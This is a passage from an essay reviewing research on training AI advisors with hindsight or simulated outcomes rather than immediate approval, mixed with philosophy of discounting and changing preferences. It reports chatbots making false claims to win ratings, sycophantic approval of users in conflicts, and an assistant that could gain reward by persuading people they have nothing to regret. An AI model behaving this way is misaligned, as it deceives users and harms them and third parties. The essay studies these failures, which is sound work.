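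It is somewhat unclear how much of the hindsight was simulated. The January 2025 version describes a system that gives the customer "ground truth information about the outcome", presumably from the table. The later version describes a world model that simulates the outcome, but reports the same −0.71 and +0.18. The run with the assistant's own model is therefore the most informative. Liang and colleagues say this model simulated outcomes less accurately, but true utility was still positive.

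The training also had some effect beyond shopping. On a benchmark that tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate approval and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight. The gain was modest, but the model had practiced only on shopping, so it probably learned something about honesty that was not specific to shopping.

### Testing the chatbots on people

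Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant was given a requirement for the product and asked questions about features or prices. After reading answers the model had written in advance, participants decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

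| Measure | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Liang and colleagues also report that the rate of false claims across the ten shopping scenarios was 80% for the chatbot trained on immediate approval and 0% for the other.

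This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can help real people, at least in a simple task. But the participants spent no money of their own, were assigned their preferences and typically finished in under five minutes. Their hindsight consisted of reading whether a product had a feature. Ratings from people who have acted on advice in their own lives are a harder test.

In a separate check, the researchers compared the simulated customer's preferences with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The simulated customer agreed with the majority every time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. Using the majority also hides how much people disagreed, which matters much more for promises than for televisions.

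### How many years to simulate

A customer finds out quickly whether she bought the right television, but the daughter might regret or welcome the move for decades. A simulation has to stop somewhere, so Liang and colleagues prove a lemma about how much an evaluator can miss. Suppose she compares two pieces of advice after N simulated steps. The difference in value that she sees is off by at most

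γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the values of the best and worst possible moments. In the worst case, every moment after step N would be as good as possible under one piece of advice and as bad as possible under the other. The first missing moment has a weight of γ^(N+1), the next γ^(N+2), and so on, and the formula is the sum of that series.

Suppose each step is a year, each year is worth between 0 and 1, and the simulation stops at N = 40.

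| Discount factor γ | Weight of year 40 | Most that the simulated years can be worth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 9.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 34 | 66 |

The evaluator misses almost nothing when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, the years left out of the simulation could outweigh those in it, and she would need to simulate about 660 years to reduce the error to 0.13. If γ = 1, so that later years count in full, the formula puts no limit on the error.

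Liang and colleagues also work out what this means for an evaluator who chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. If one piece of advice is better by one point over the whole future, an evaluator who saw that whole future would choose it about 73% of the time. After a 40-year simulation with γ = 0.9, she would choose it between 70% and 76% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the guarantee is useless because it allows her to choose the better advice anywhere from almost never to almost always.

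The lemma covers only the error from stopping the simulation early and assumes that the simulated steps are accurate. The experiments did not test it, because each simulated future was a single purchase and the true utility score involved no discounting.

### Should later years count for less?

The guarantee depends on discounting, which philosophers and economists have disputed for nearly a century. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones, and blamed this on weakness of imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The wound hurts as much as one inflicted tomorrow would, and Parfit held that the delay itself makes no moral difference.

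One reply is that the future may never arrive. If a person has a 10% chance of dying each year, an annual discount factor of 0.9 weights each future year by the probability that the person lives through it. Parfit answered that we should then weight effects by their probability rather than their delay, since some distant effects are nearly certain. This answer suits RLHS because a world model can include the father's death in some of its simulated futures. Also discounting the simulated futures for his risk of death would count that risk twice.

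Other defenses of discounting concern what happens without it. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that giving all generations equal weight would require people alive now to make unreasonable sacrifices for the many who come later. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that some plausible conditions for ranking endless futures imply a preference for having good things sooner. These arguments are stronger for a government planning for centuries than for a family choosing a care home.

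Parfit himself allowed something like discounting within a single life. He thought it could be rational for someone to care less about her distant future if few memories, intentions and traits would connect her to her future self. This might allow the daughter to give less weight to her own guilt in 20 years. With γ = 0.9, that guilt would count for about an eighth as much as guilt today. But the argument doesn't justify discounting her father's distress in the same way. A developer who applies one value of γ to both has made a moral choice, even if it looks like a technical setting.

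The developer could avoid discounting by simulating until everyone affected has died. If the daughter has at most 60 years to live, a 60-year simulation would cover the rest of her life, but a model would have to predict all 60 years.

### Longer chains of consequences

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates consequences further ahead, using a language model to project how advice might affect society. The model generates events that could follow from an answer, then events that could follow from those, and labels each with its likelihood, time scale and severity. It then describes how the events would affect different groups of people. The assistant uses these descriptions to rewrite its answer, and the researchers train it to prefer the rewritten version.

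On a set of plainly harmful requests, GPT-4o preferred the rewritten answers over those from three other methods in 92% to 95% of cases. On requests hidden in long, deceptive stories, it preferred them in only 52% to 61%. These results show that thinking about consequences helped a model recognize dangerous requests, but not that the predicted consequences were accurate, because GPT-4o judged the answers and no one observed the actual outcomes.

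The researchers tried one historical case, a disguised version of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. An engineer asks for software that detects a test and changes the engine's behavior. The assistant first gave instructions, but advised against the plan after the simulation predicted investigations and public anger. The model's training data probably included a lot about the real scandal, so even with the company's name removed, the simulation may have reproduced the known outcome instead of predicting it.

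Of the errors the researchers found in the projected chains, 71.6% were causal, meaning that one event did not plausibly lead to the next. (This is a share of the errors and doesn't measure how often they occurred.) Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not properly model the uncertainty in a chain of events. Even if each step independently had a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step chain would be entirely right only about 35% of the time. Simulating for longer reduces the error described by Liang and colleagues' lemma but gives the world model more chances to go wrong.

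Sun and colleagues say an advantage of their approach is that the simulator needs no moral values, since it only predicts events. But their simulator also rates how severe each event is, and the system uses those ratings to decide which events to consider. If the simulator rated a broken promise as minor, the system might leave it out before anyone could judge it.

An inaccurate simulator can still be good enough for training. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that learned to interview patients by practicing on simulated ones. The simulation correctly showed that training had improved every category of clinical skill, but it got the size of the improvements wrong and could not identify the cases in which one model would do better than another. The improvement held up when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the interviews. In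 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behavior, training more than halved the rate at which the model treated patients as less urgent than they were, though some failures remained.

Predicting the direction of each effect correctly may be enough when all the consequences favor the same answer. In the daughter's case they conflict, so whether the advice looks good depends on the size of each effect, and the psychiatric simulator got those sizes wrong.

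### Predicting how a person will react

If a language model stands in for the daughter, it has to predict her verdict as well as her circumstances. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested a similar skill with a long-running Dutch survey. They gave models information about 500 people, including answers from before 2023, and had the models predict those people's later answers. GPT-5.4 got 47.8% of the answers exactly right with no information about the person. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result with personal information, at 53.6%.

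Personal information helped more with the overall spread of answers, particularly on family, politics and religion. The models were less accurate about social life and personality, which depend more on a person's own experience. They did worst on questions that divided people and on people whose answers were unusual. A simulated daughter would therefore tend to resemble a typical daughter. If the real one cared far more than most people about keeping her word, the simulation could easily fail to reflect that.

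*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports more encouraging figures from an earlier study in which models used interviews to imitate particular people. These models scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for models that had only demographic information. The scores account for people not always repeating their own answers. The interview-based models' score fell to 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices instead of describing their views.

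Developers can train simulators to predict ratings, but this may make them less realistic in other ways. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that simulators trained on ratings alone were the best at reproducing users' feedback and the worst at writing realistic messages. Adding users' thoughts and comments to the training made the messages more realistic but the ratings less accurate. A simulated daughter might therefore give the right score without plausible reasons, which would make it hard to tell whether her standard was related to the promise.

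None of these studies tests whether a model can predict someone's later regret about a real decision. The surveys measure fairly stable attitudes, and the user simulators predict ratings of a conversation. Regret about a parent's move is harder to predict because it depends on future events and on how the person comes to see them.

Using the real daughter as the evaluator would solve only part of this problem. *Hi-EF* (2024) describes the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson's finding that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long future events will affect them. If the daughter reads an account in which her father asks to go home every evening for six months, she no longer has to predict his behavior. But she still has to imagine how she would feel after living through it, and she may overestimate her distress. The shoppers did not have to predict their feelings,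 since they only had to check whether the product had the feature they had been told to want.

### The care-home question without a table

Applying RLHS to the daughter's question would have some advantages over waiting for the outcome. A developer can simulate both moving and staying at home, whereas the family will live through only one of them. The world model can generate each future a hundred times, so a single unlucky fall doesn't have to decide the rating. Simulation is also fast. Liang and colleagues generated a full set of comparisons in a little over two days, and no family has to suffer from bad advice to produce the data.

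But the developer has no table to check the simulated events against. Suppose the move is worth +2 if the father settles and −2 if he does not, while staying at home is worth 0. If his true chance of settling is 40%, the move is worth −0.4 on average. If the world model estimated the chance at 70%, the average would come out at +0.8, and the assistant would learn to recommend the move to him and to every family like his. Running the simulation a hundred times would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

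Records of real moves could reduce this problem. A developer could train the world model on delayed outcomes, as in the forecasting experiments, and then use it to simulate new cases. This would probably improve the model's estimates of falls and hospital visits, but it would help less with the father's experience, which families and staff may describe differently.

It is also harder to keep the conversation out of the world model's input. In the shop, the world model needed only the customer's choice of option A, B, C or nothing. The assistant might advise the daughter to visit every evening for the first two weeks, and whether she does so could affect how her father settles. The world model therefore needs a detailed account of what she did, which should not repeat the assistant's assurances about how well the advice would work.

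If the simulated account of the following months says she is relieved that she made the right choice, the world model has largely determined her judgment. If the account leaves out her feelings, she has to imagine them, and is prone to the errors that Gilbert and Wilson found. The evaluator in RLHS also considers the earlier conversation, so the assistant could still get a better rating by persuading her that the promise did not matter.

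U also includes only the user's utility. Nobody else had a stake in the television, but the father has the largest stake in the move, and his distress affects U only as far as his daughter cares about it. A developer could add his utility to the formula, but would again have to choose the weights.

Liang and colleagues recognize some of these limits. They expect that complicated decisions will need simulations that adapt to the situation, and they suggest modeling individual users, because people can value the same outcome differently. Better simulations could show the daughter much of what the move would be like, but they would not settle whether her promise was binding. To score the assistant as the researchers scored the shopping chatbot, the developer would have to record in the hidden table whether the promise was binding, and the assistant would learn whatever answer the developer had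 put there.

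## What people say after acting on AI advice

In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people lowered their ratings of the misleading chatbot as soon as they learned whether the product met their needs. Advice about a quarrel or a breakup can't be checked against a list of product features, and months may pass before anyone can tell whether it was good. Few researchers have gone back to ask people how such advice turned out. The largest study to look at this searched old conversations for signs of what people thought after acting on the advice.

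### Approval before and after

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. To estimate how common these were, they had language models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To find out how users rated such conversations, they classified 563,612 earlier ones that had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

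| What Claude could distort | Example | Frequency of severe risk | Approval when the risk was moderate or severe | Approval when the distortion had apparently happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user's family is spying on her | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | A user relies on Claude to decide whether her partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
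| Actions | A user sends her ex-partner messages exactly as Claude wrote them | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. Across all rated conversations, 79.8% of ratings were positive. The share was higher for risky conversations in every category, as critics of immediate approval would expect. Where the distortion had apparently happened, approval was well below average for value judgments and actions, but above average for false beliefs, presumably because people who still hold a false belief see nothing wrong.

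Sharma and colleagues define distortion by the user's own values. When a woman leaves her husband because Claude called him toxic, her judgment counts as distorted if it conflicts with her own values, whether or not he was toxic. Even with perfect data of this kind, a developer could learn only whether people later disown their judgments, not whether the judgments were wrong.

Much of the drop in approval follows from how the researchers identified the cases, so it may not mean that people see bad advice more clearly once they have acted on it. To spot distorted actions, the researchers told the classifier to look for regret that the user blamed on Claude. A user who wrote "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would count, but one who was pleased with the result would not.

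Suppose 1,000 people send a message that Claude wrote and then rate the conversation. Of these, 900 are happy with the result, and 90% of them give a thumbs-up. The other 100 regret sending it, and only 20% of them give a thumbs-up. Overall approval is 83%, slightly above average. A classifier that detects regret would select only the 100 unhappy users, and approval in that sample would be 20%.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that expressions of regret explain the lower ratings. The high approval when users adopted false beliefs has a similar problem, because the sign that a user had adopted a belief was often a grateful remark such as "you've opened my eyes".

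The result for value judgments is the least certain. The researchers found no clear cases in the December conversations of a user adopting a distorted value judgment, so there were probably few in the rated sample either. They warn that such cases may still exist, because their method could find one only if the user recognized the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. They compare users who miss the harm to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realize it only years later. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore miss some of the users most affected by bad moral advice.

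Asking the same person about the same answer twice would be better. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* reports a study that did this. Some participants changed their ratings after trying a recommendation, and others after a conversation or a workplace message reminded them of it. Trust was the only rated quality that changed by a statistically significant amount, and most of those changes were downward. The evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.045 and the researchers tested several qualities.

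High approval for risky answers affects a model only if it influences the reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented conversations, they generated 32 answers with Claude and selected the ones the reward model scored highest. This selection did not much change how common risky answers were.

In one of these conversations, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten by early afternoon asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer, which the reward model scored at 0.838, told her to stop working, eat something and then spend 45 minutes on her report. Another, scored at −0.139, gave much the same advice but left the decision to her. The researchers count the first answer as the disempowering one, but it is hard to see how it would harm her, and she might well be grateful for it a week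 later.

### A trial with a follow-up

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a randomized trial with 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT‑4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone to report what they had done and how they were feeling, and about 95% did.

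In the groups that discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the control group, which got advice about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. People were about as likely to follow advice when the stakes were high, and 62% of those who considered their problem very severe reported following it.

These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behavior when an incentive depended on it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

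Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on topics such as depression, anxiety and mood into one well-being score. A developer could have drawn several rewards from the trial, and a model would have learned something different from each.

| Possible reward | What the trial found | What training on it would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being right after the conversation | 0.09 points lower for people who had discussed a problem than for those who had discussed hobbies | Steering people away from their problems |
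| Answer to "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" after two to three weeks | About 1 point higher on a 5-point scale among people who had followed the advice, in both groups | Giving advice that people are likely to follow, on any subject |
| Well-being after two to three weeks | No detectable difference between the groups | Very little |

The second reward may be misleading, although it looks the most promising. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, even if the advice doesn't help. Advice about hobbies did just as well, which makes this explanation more plausible.

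For the third reward, the estimated difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. An average near zero could result from some advice helping and some hurting. But the share of people who got markedly worse on screening questions for depression or anxiety was similar in every group, at about 6% to 8%, so there was no sign that the advice had harmed an unusual number of people. The researchers had also filtered out potentially harmful messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants.

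A training process would have to learn from individual cases, and a person's well-being after three weeks depends mostly on other things in her life. The trial found one difference between versions of the assistant. Well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher when GPT‑4o had personal information about the user. Detecting this effect took around 2,000 advice-seekers, and the difference between two answers to the same question will often be subtler.

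Well-being can also be a misleading measure of moral advice. A man who follows advice to confess an affair may feel worse for months, so a developer who rewarded well-being after three weeks would train the assistant to suggest keeping quiet.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

In experiments on flattery, people could feel better without doing the right thing. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but on average the models approved of the poster's behavior 51% of the time.

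Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives an example in which someone had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit readers had blamed and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. The table shows the effect of approval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

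| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer who rewarded immediate approval would therefore favor the AI that left people less willing to make up with the other person. In their messages to that person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving AI reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants didn't seem to notice the bias, since they rated both kinds of AI as equally objective. In the 801-person experiment, telling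 participants that a human had written the reply did not change its effect on their judgment.

These are strong results about immediate approval, but they don't show how useful later verdicts would be. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions soon after the exchange. They did not check whether people went on to apologize, whether the relationships recovered, or whether anyone later regretted how they had handled the conflict.

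It is also unclear how many participants with real conflicts owed anyone an apology, because nobody had judged those conflicts the way Reddit readers had judged the imagined ones. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving AI persuading people to apologize. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took it as approval.

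How much approval an AI should give is disputed. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* agrees with a critic that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

A longer study comes closer to measuring a delayed outcome. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The flattering AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. A developer could use such a measure to penalize flattery in general, but not to determine whether a particular user should have apologized to her sister.

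Developers can reduce flattery without waiting for outcomes. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, trained with new data on personal guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. The company also said that what good guidance means and how to measure it remain open questions.

### An optional mode trained on regret and progress

In a 2026 conference paper, *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar, Tay and Vold argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training could remain the default, and they consider it reasonable for tasks such as coding and summarizing. The design depends on when the developer measures success, whose interests count, and how the assistant behaves toward the user.

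They suggest asking people days or weeks later about their regret, their clarity about the situation and their progress toward their goals. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" might be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it every few days for weeks can keep the user from facing the likely truth. A rating of any single answer would miss this.

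Of the three proposed training signals, the one that needs the fewest resources is a score for each reply, based on habits that psychologists associate with well-being. These include leaving an uncertain situation uncertain and inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. Researchers would still need to check that these habits lead to better outcomes. The second signal needs more resources and comes from a model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, so training doesn't have to wait for the result. The third, which needs the most, compares whole conversations by what happened afterwards and favors those that people regretted less.

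Asking raters to think ahead takes even less effort. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the same four researchers had participants rank six replies both by what the advice-seeker would most want to receive immediately and by which would help most in the longer run. The paper notes that the second ranking is a judgment made during the study, not an observed outcome. That ranking may still discourage empty reassurance.

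Users would choose whether the assistant acted as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks through the problem with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals. The user could always overrule it or switch it to another role.

Anderson and colleagues discuss the objection that training a model to improve people's lives is paternalistic, because people disagree about what a good life is and the company may end up pushing its own view. They reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be free to leave. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and say that someone should audit those too.

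This is a good answer for someone who wants to drink less and asks for a coach. It is less convincing on moral questions, because the user may not have stated any goal that settles them. The daughter did not ask for help becoming someone who keeps her promises. A coach that challenges her about the promise to her father applies a standard she didn't supply, but one that says nothing treats the promise as unimportant unless she raises it.

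Training an assistant to reduce regret is also risky, because it could do so by persuading people that they have nothing to regret instead of helping them make better decisions. Cheng and colleagues' approving AI was good at this kind of persuasion. A developer who rewarded only low regret could therefore bring back the flattery that the new mode was supposed to remove. Anderson and colleagues would also train for truthfulness and limit unjustified agreement, which should help with factual claims. But for a claim such as "you did nothing wrong", the developer would first have to decide when agreement is justified.

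Another objection is that follow-up surveys are noisy and could intrude on people's privacy. The proposal is to ask only volunteers and collect as little as possible. Anderson and colleagues point out that the usual alternatives, such as how long users stay with a product, also influence people's lives without anyone checking the effects. Missing answers could still bias the results, as with the care-home families. The UK trial kept nearly all of its participants, but the researchers had recruited them through a research platform, and ordinary users would have less reason to answer.

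### When the person harmed is not the user

Regret, progress and well-being measure how advice turned out for the user, but personal advice is often about someone else. In the Claude study, risky conversations about beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, and those about values were most often about the character of people in the user's life. Claude described partners as narcissistic, abusive or cowardly, and some users ended relationships based on its moral judgments. The partners could not rate Claude's responses and may never have known it was involved. The UK trial asked participants how valuable the advice was for other people, but did not ask those people themselves.

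Suppose a woman has quarreled with her brother and asks an assistant whether to apologize. If she does not, a year later she rates the result +3, because she is relieved to be rid of him, and he rates it −4. If she does, she rates it +1 and he rates it +2. A reward based on her rating alone favors not apologizing. If the developer adds her brother's rating with a weight of w, the reward is 1 + 2w for apologizing and 3 − 4w for not apologizing. Apologizing has the higher reward when w is greater than 1/3.

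Giving everyone equal weight would favor the apology here, but it can't be right in every case. If a woman leaves a violent boyfriend, he may honestly report that he is miserable, but his misery is no reason for her to have stayed. To exclude his report, the developer has to make a moral judgment about which complaints are justified, and more follow-up surveys would not provide that judgment.

Anderson and colleagues suggest treating harm to others as a constraint. The assistant would try to improve the user's life, but even a large gain for her could not make up for serious harm to someone else. They would also check whether the assistant affirms some groups of people more readily than others. This is safer than relying on the user's later satisfaction to reflect everyone's interests. But the developer still has to define harm, and the boyfriend would say that being left harmed him. The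 user can also overrule the coach, but her brother can't.

Getting information from the other person would be difficult in any case. A company that contacted the brother would reveal that his sister had discussed him with an AI, and he never agreed to take part. He might also be no fairer a judge than she is. Outsiders could be more neutral, but they usually hear only one side, as the Reddit readers did. In the care-home case, the father may be unable to describe how he feels, so the developer would probably have to rely mainly on his daughter, who broke the promise, to learn how that affected him.

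## When the advice changes the person who later judges it

Suppose the daughter moves her father into the care home and says six months later that she is glad she did. A developer training on hindsight verdicts would count this in favor of the advice, since she now knows how the move went. But what she cares about may also have changed, partly because of the move and what the assistant told her. If so, her being glad is weaker evidence that she chose well.

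### Being glad afterwards

People often make decisions by imagining how they will look back on them. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, starts with a harmless example. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, realized that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. She then applies the same reasoning to harder decisions:

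- The parents of a deaf baby can choose a cochlear implant, which would allow him to hear. If they refuse it, he will probably become a happy deaf adult. They will love the person he has become and be glad they refused.
- A girl of 14 is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait.
- A pregnant woman is considering an abortion. If she continues the pregnancy, she will love the child and be glad she did.
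- Someone who likes her own laziness and distrust of authority could join the Army Reserves. The army would make her tougher and more obedient, and she would come to value the change.

Harman thinks that future gladness does not justify any of these choices, even when nothing is wrong with the gladness. The young mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her child away. She need not be confused, unlike someone who is happy with a terrible decision because of a drug, or an explorer who believes a wasted trip was worthwhile because of misleading evidence.

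Harman therefore looks for a hidden premise. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. I will be glad I made this choice, and my gladness will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse at knowing the facts or judging values, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
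4. So I should make it.

She calls the second premise Reflection for Desires and argues that it is false. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth doesn't change between now and next year, so it makes sense to defer to a later self who knows more. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. The mother's love for her child gives her a reason to be glad at 20. She didn't have this reason at 14, because there was no child to love.

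Parfit had discussed a similar girl in *Reasons and Persons*. If she waits, she will have a different child, so having a baby now isn't worse for that baby, provided his life is worth living. Harman notes that Parfit also thought the mother could reasonably not regret her choice. A follow-up survey might therefore get no complaint from the mother or the child, even if she should have waited.

The example of the deaf baby is more controversial. Harman assumes that the distinctive experiences of being deaf don't make up for the ways deafness limits a person's life, which many deaf people dispute. But her case against the second premise doesn't depend on this assumption, because the example of the 14-year-old is enough.

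The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had later. A developer who asked only afterwards would get a good rating for either piece of advice. Comparing how glad people are doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the baby, she would find the thought of life without that child unbearable, but if she didn't, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been sensible. Rewarding the stronger feeling would favor the advice to have the baby.

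It would be safer to reward advice only if the person would be glad to have followed it and would regret not following it. None of Harman's examples counts against this rule, although she leaves open whether others might. But a developer sees only one of the two futures and would have to simulate the other.

Harman still thinks that being glad is usually good evidence. She would be glad she worked on the paper because that was the better choice. Gladness is not good evidence when it comes from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The daughter's gladness supports the advice if she is glad that she and her father are both sleeping better. But it is almost no evidence about whether she should have moved him if she is glad because she met her husband in the care home's visiting room.

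### New values and lowered hopes

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. She also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but they now have vampires' tastes. Someone deciding can't know what it would be like, and it is unclear whether she should go by her present values or the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that such choices depend partly on whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. The vampires' judgments are sincere and well informed, but a human who used them to decide would be putting a vampire's values ahead of her own.

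Preferences can also change because people give up hope. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasted this kind of change, which people don't notice in themselves, with deliberately learning to want what one can have. Philosophers call preferences formed in the first way adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen worried about them in people who live with lasting deprivation. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began in Bengal. About half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen thought the widows answered this way because they had learned to expect little, rather than because they were healthier.

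The daughter's father might ask to go home every evening for four months and then stop. He may have come to like the place, or he may have given up. If staff score his contentment by how often he complains, they would record the same improvement in either case. Sen and Elster give reasons to distrust some later preferences. Harman goes further and argues that even a reasonable later preference may not show that the earlier choice was right.

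### What a fully informed person would want

Other philosophers have given informed judgments much more authority. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation, that one is better. Peter Railton later developed a similar idea about a person's good. On his view, something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it (Shemmer, 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*).

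Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. If her good depends on what she would want with full information, her verdict in hindsight is valuable because she is then closer to having that information. Such accounts concern what is good for her, and whether informed verdicts also track moral facts is a separate question.

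Sobel argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the approach is unworkable. To compare all the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and reports would leave out much of that. She could imagine living the lives one after another, but each would affect how she experienced the next, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel gives the example of an Amish life, which would feel different to someone who had already lived many others. She could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but it is hard to see why anyone should trust her judgment after such a disorienting process.

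Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor". Rosati argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that the advisor may have changed too much for her wishes to carry any authority for the person she advises. Appreciating one life may also require traits that prevent someone from appreciating another. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that a person's ideals about who to become can count as part of what motivates her now. This helps only if, before the move, the daughter already hopes to become less driven by guilt.

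How far these objections apply to simulated hindsight depends on who gives the verdict. If the real daughter reads an account of the next six months, Sobel's worry about reports applies in full, but Harman's and Rosati's worries are weaker because reading about a life usually changes a person much less than living it. If a language model instead plays the daughter as she would be after six months, it may capture how her values would change, but then Harman's and Rosati's worries apply in full. The model also has to guess what she would become.

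Suppose a developer simulates both choices. The daughter who moved her father rates moving him at +3 and keeping him at home at −1. The daughter who kept him at home rates moving him at −2 and keeping him at home at +3. Each prefers the choice she made. Averaging their scores gives +0.5 for moving him and +1 for keeping him at home, but this assumes that the two daughters are equally good judges, which is in dispute.

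### Paying an assistant to change its judge

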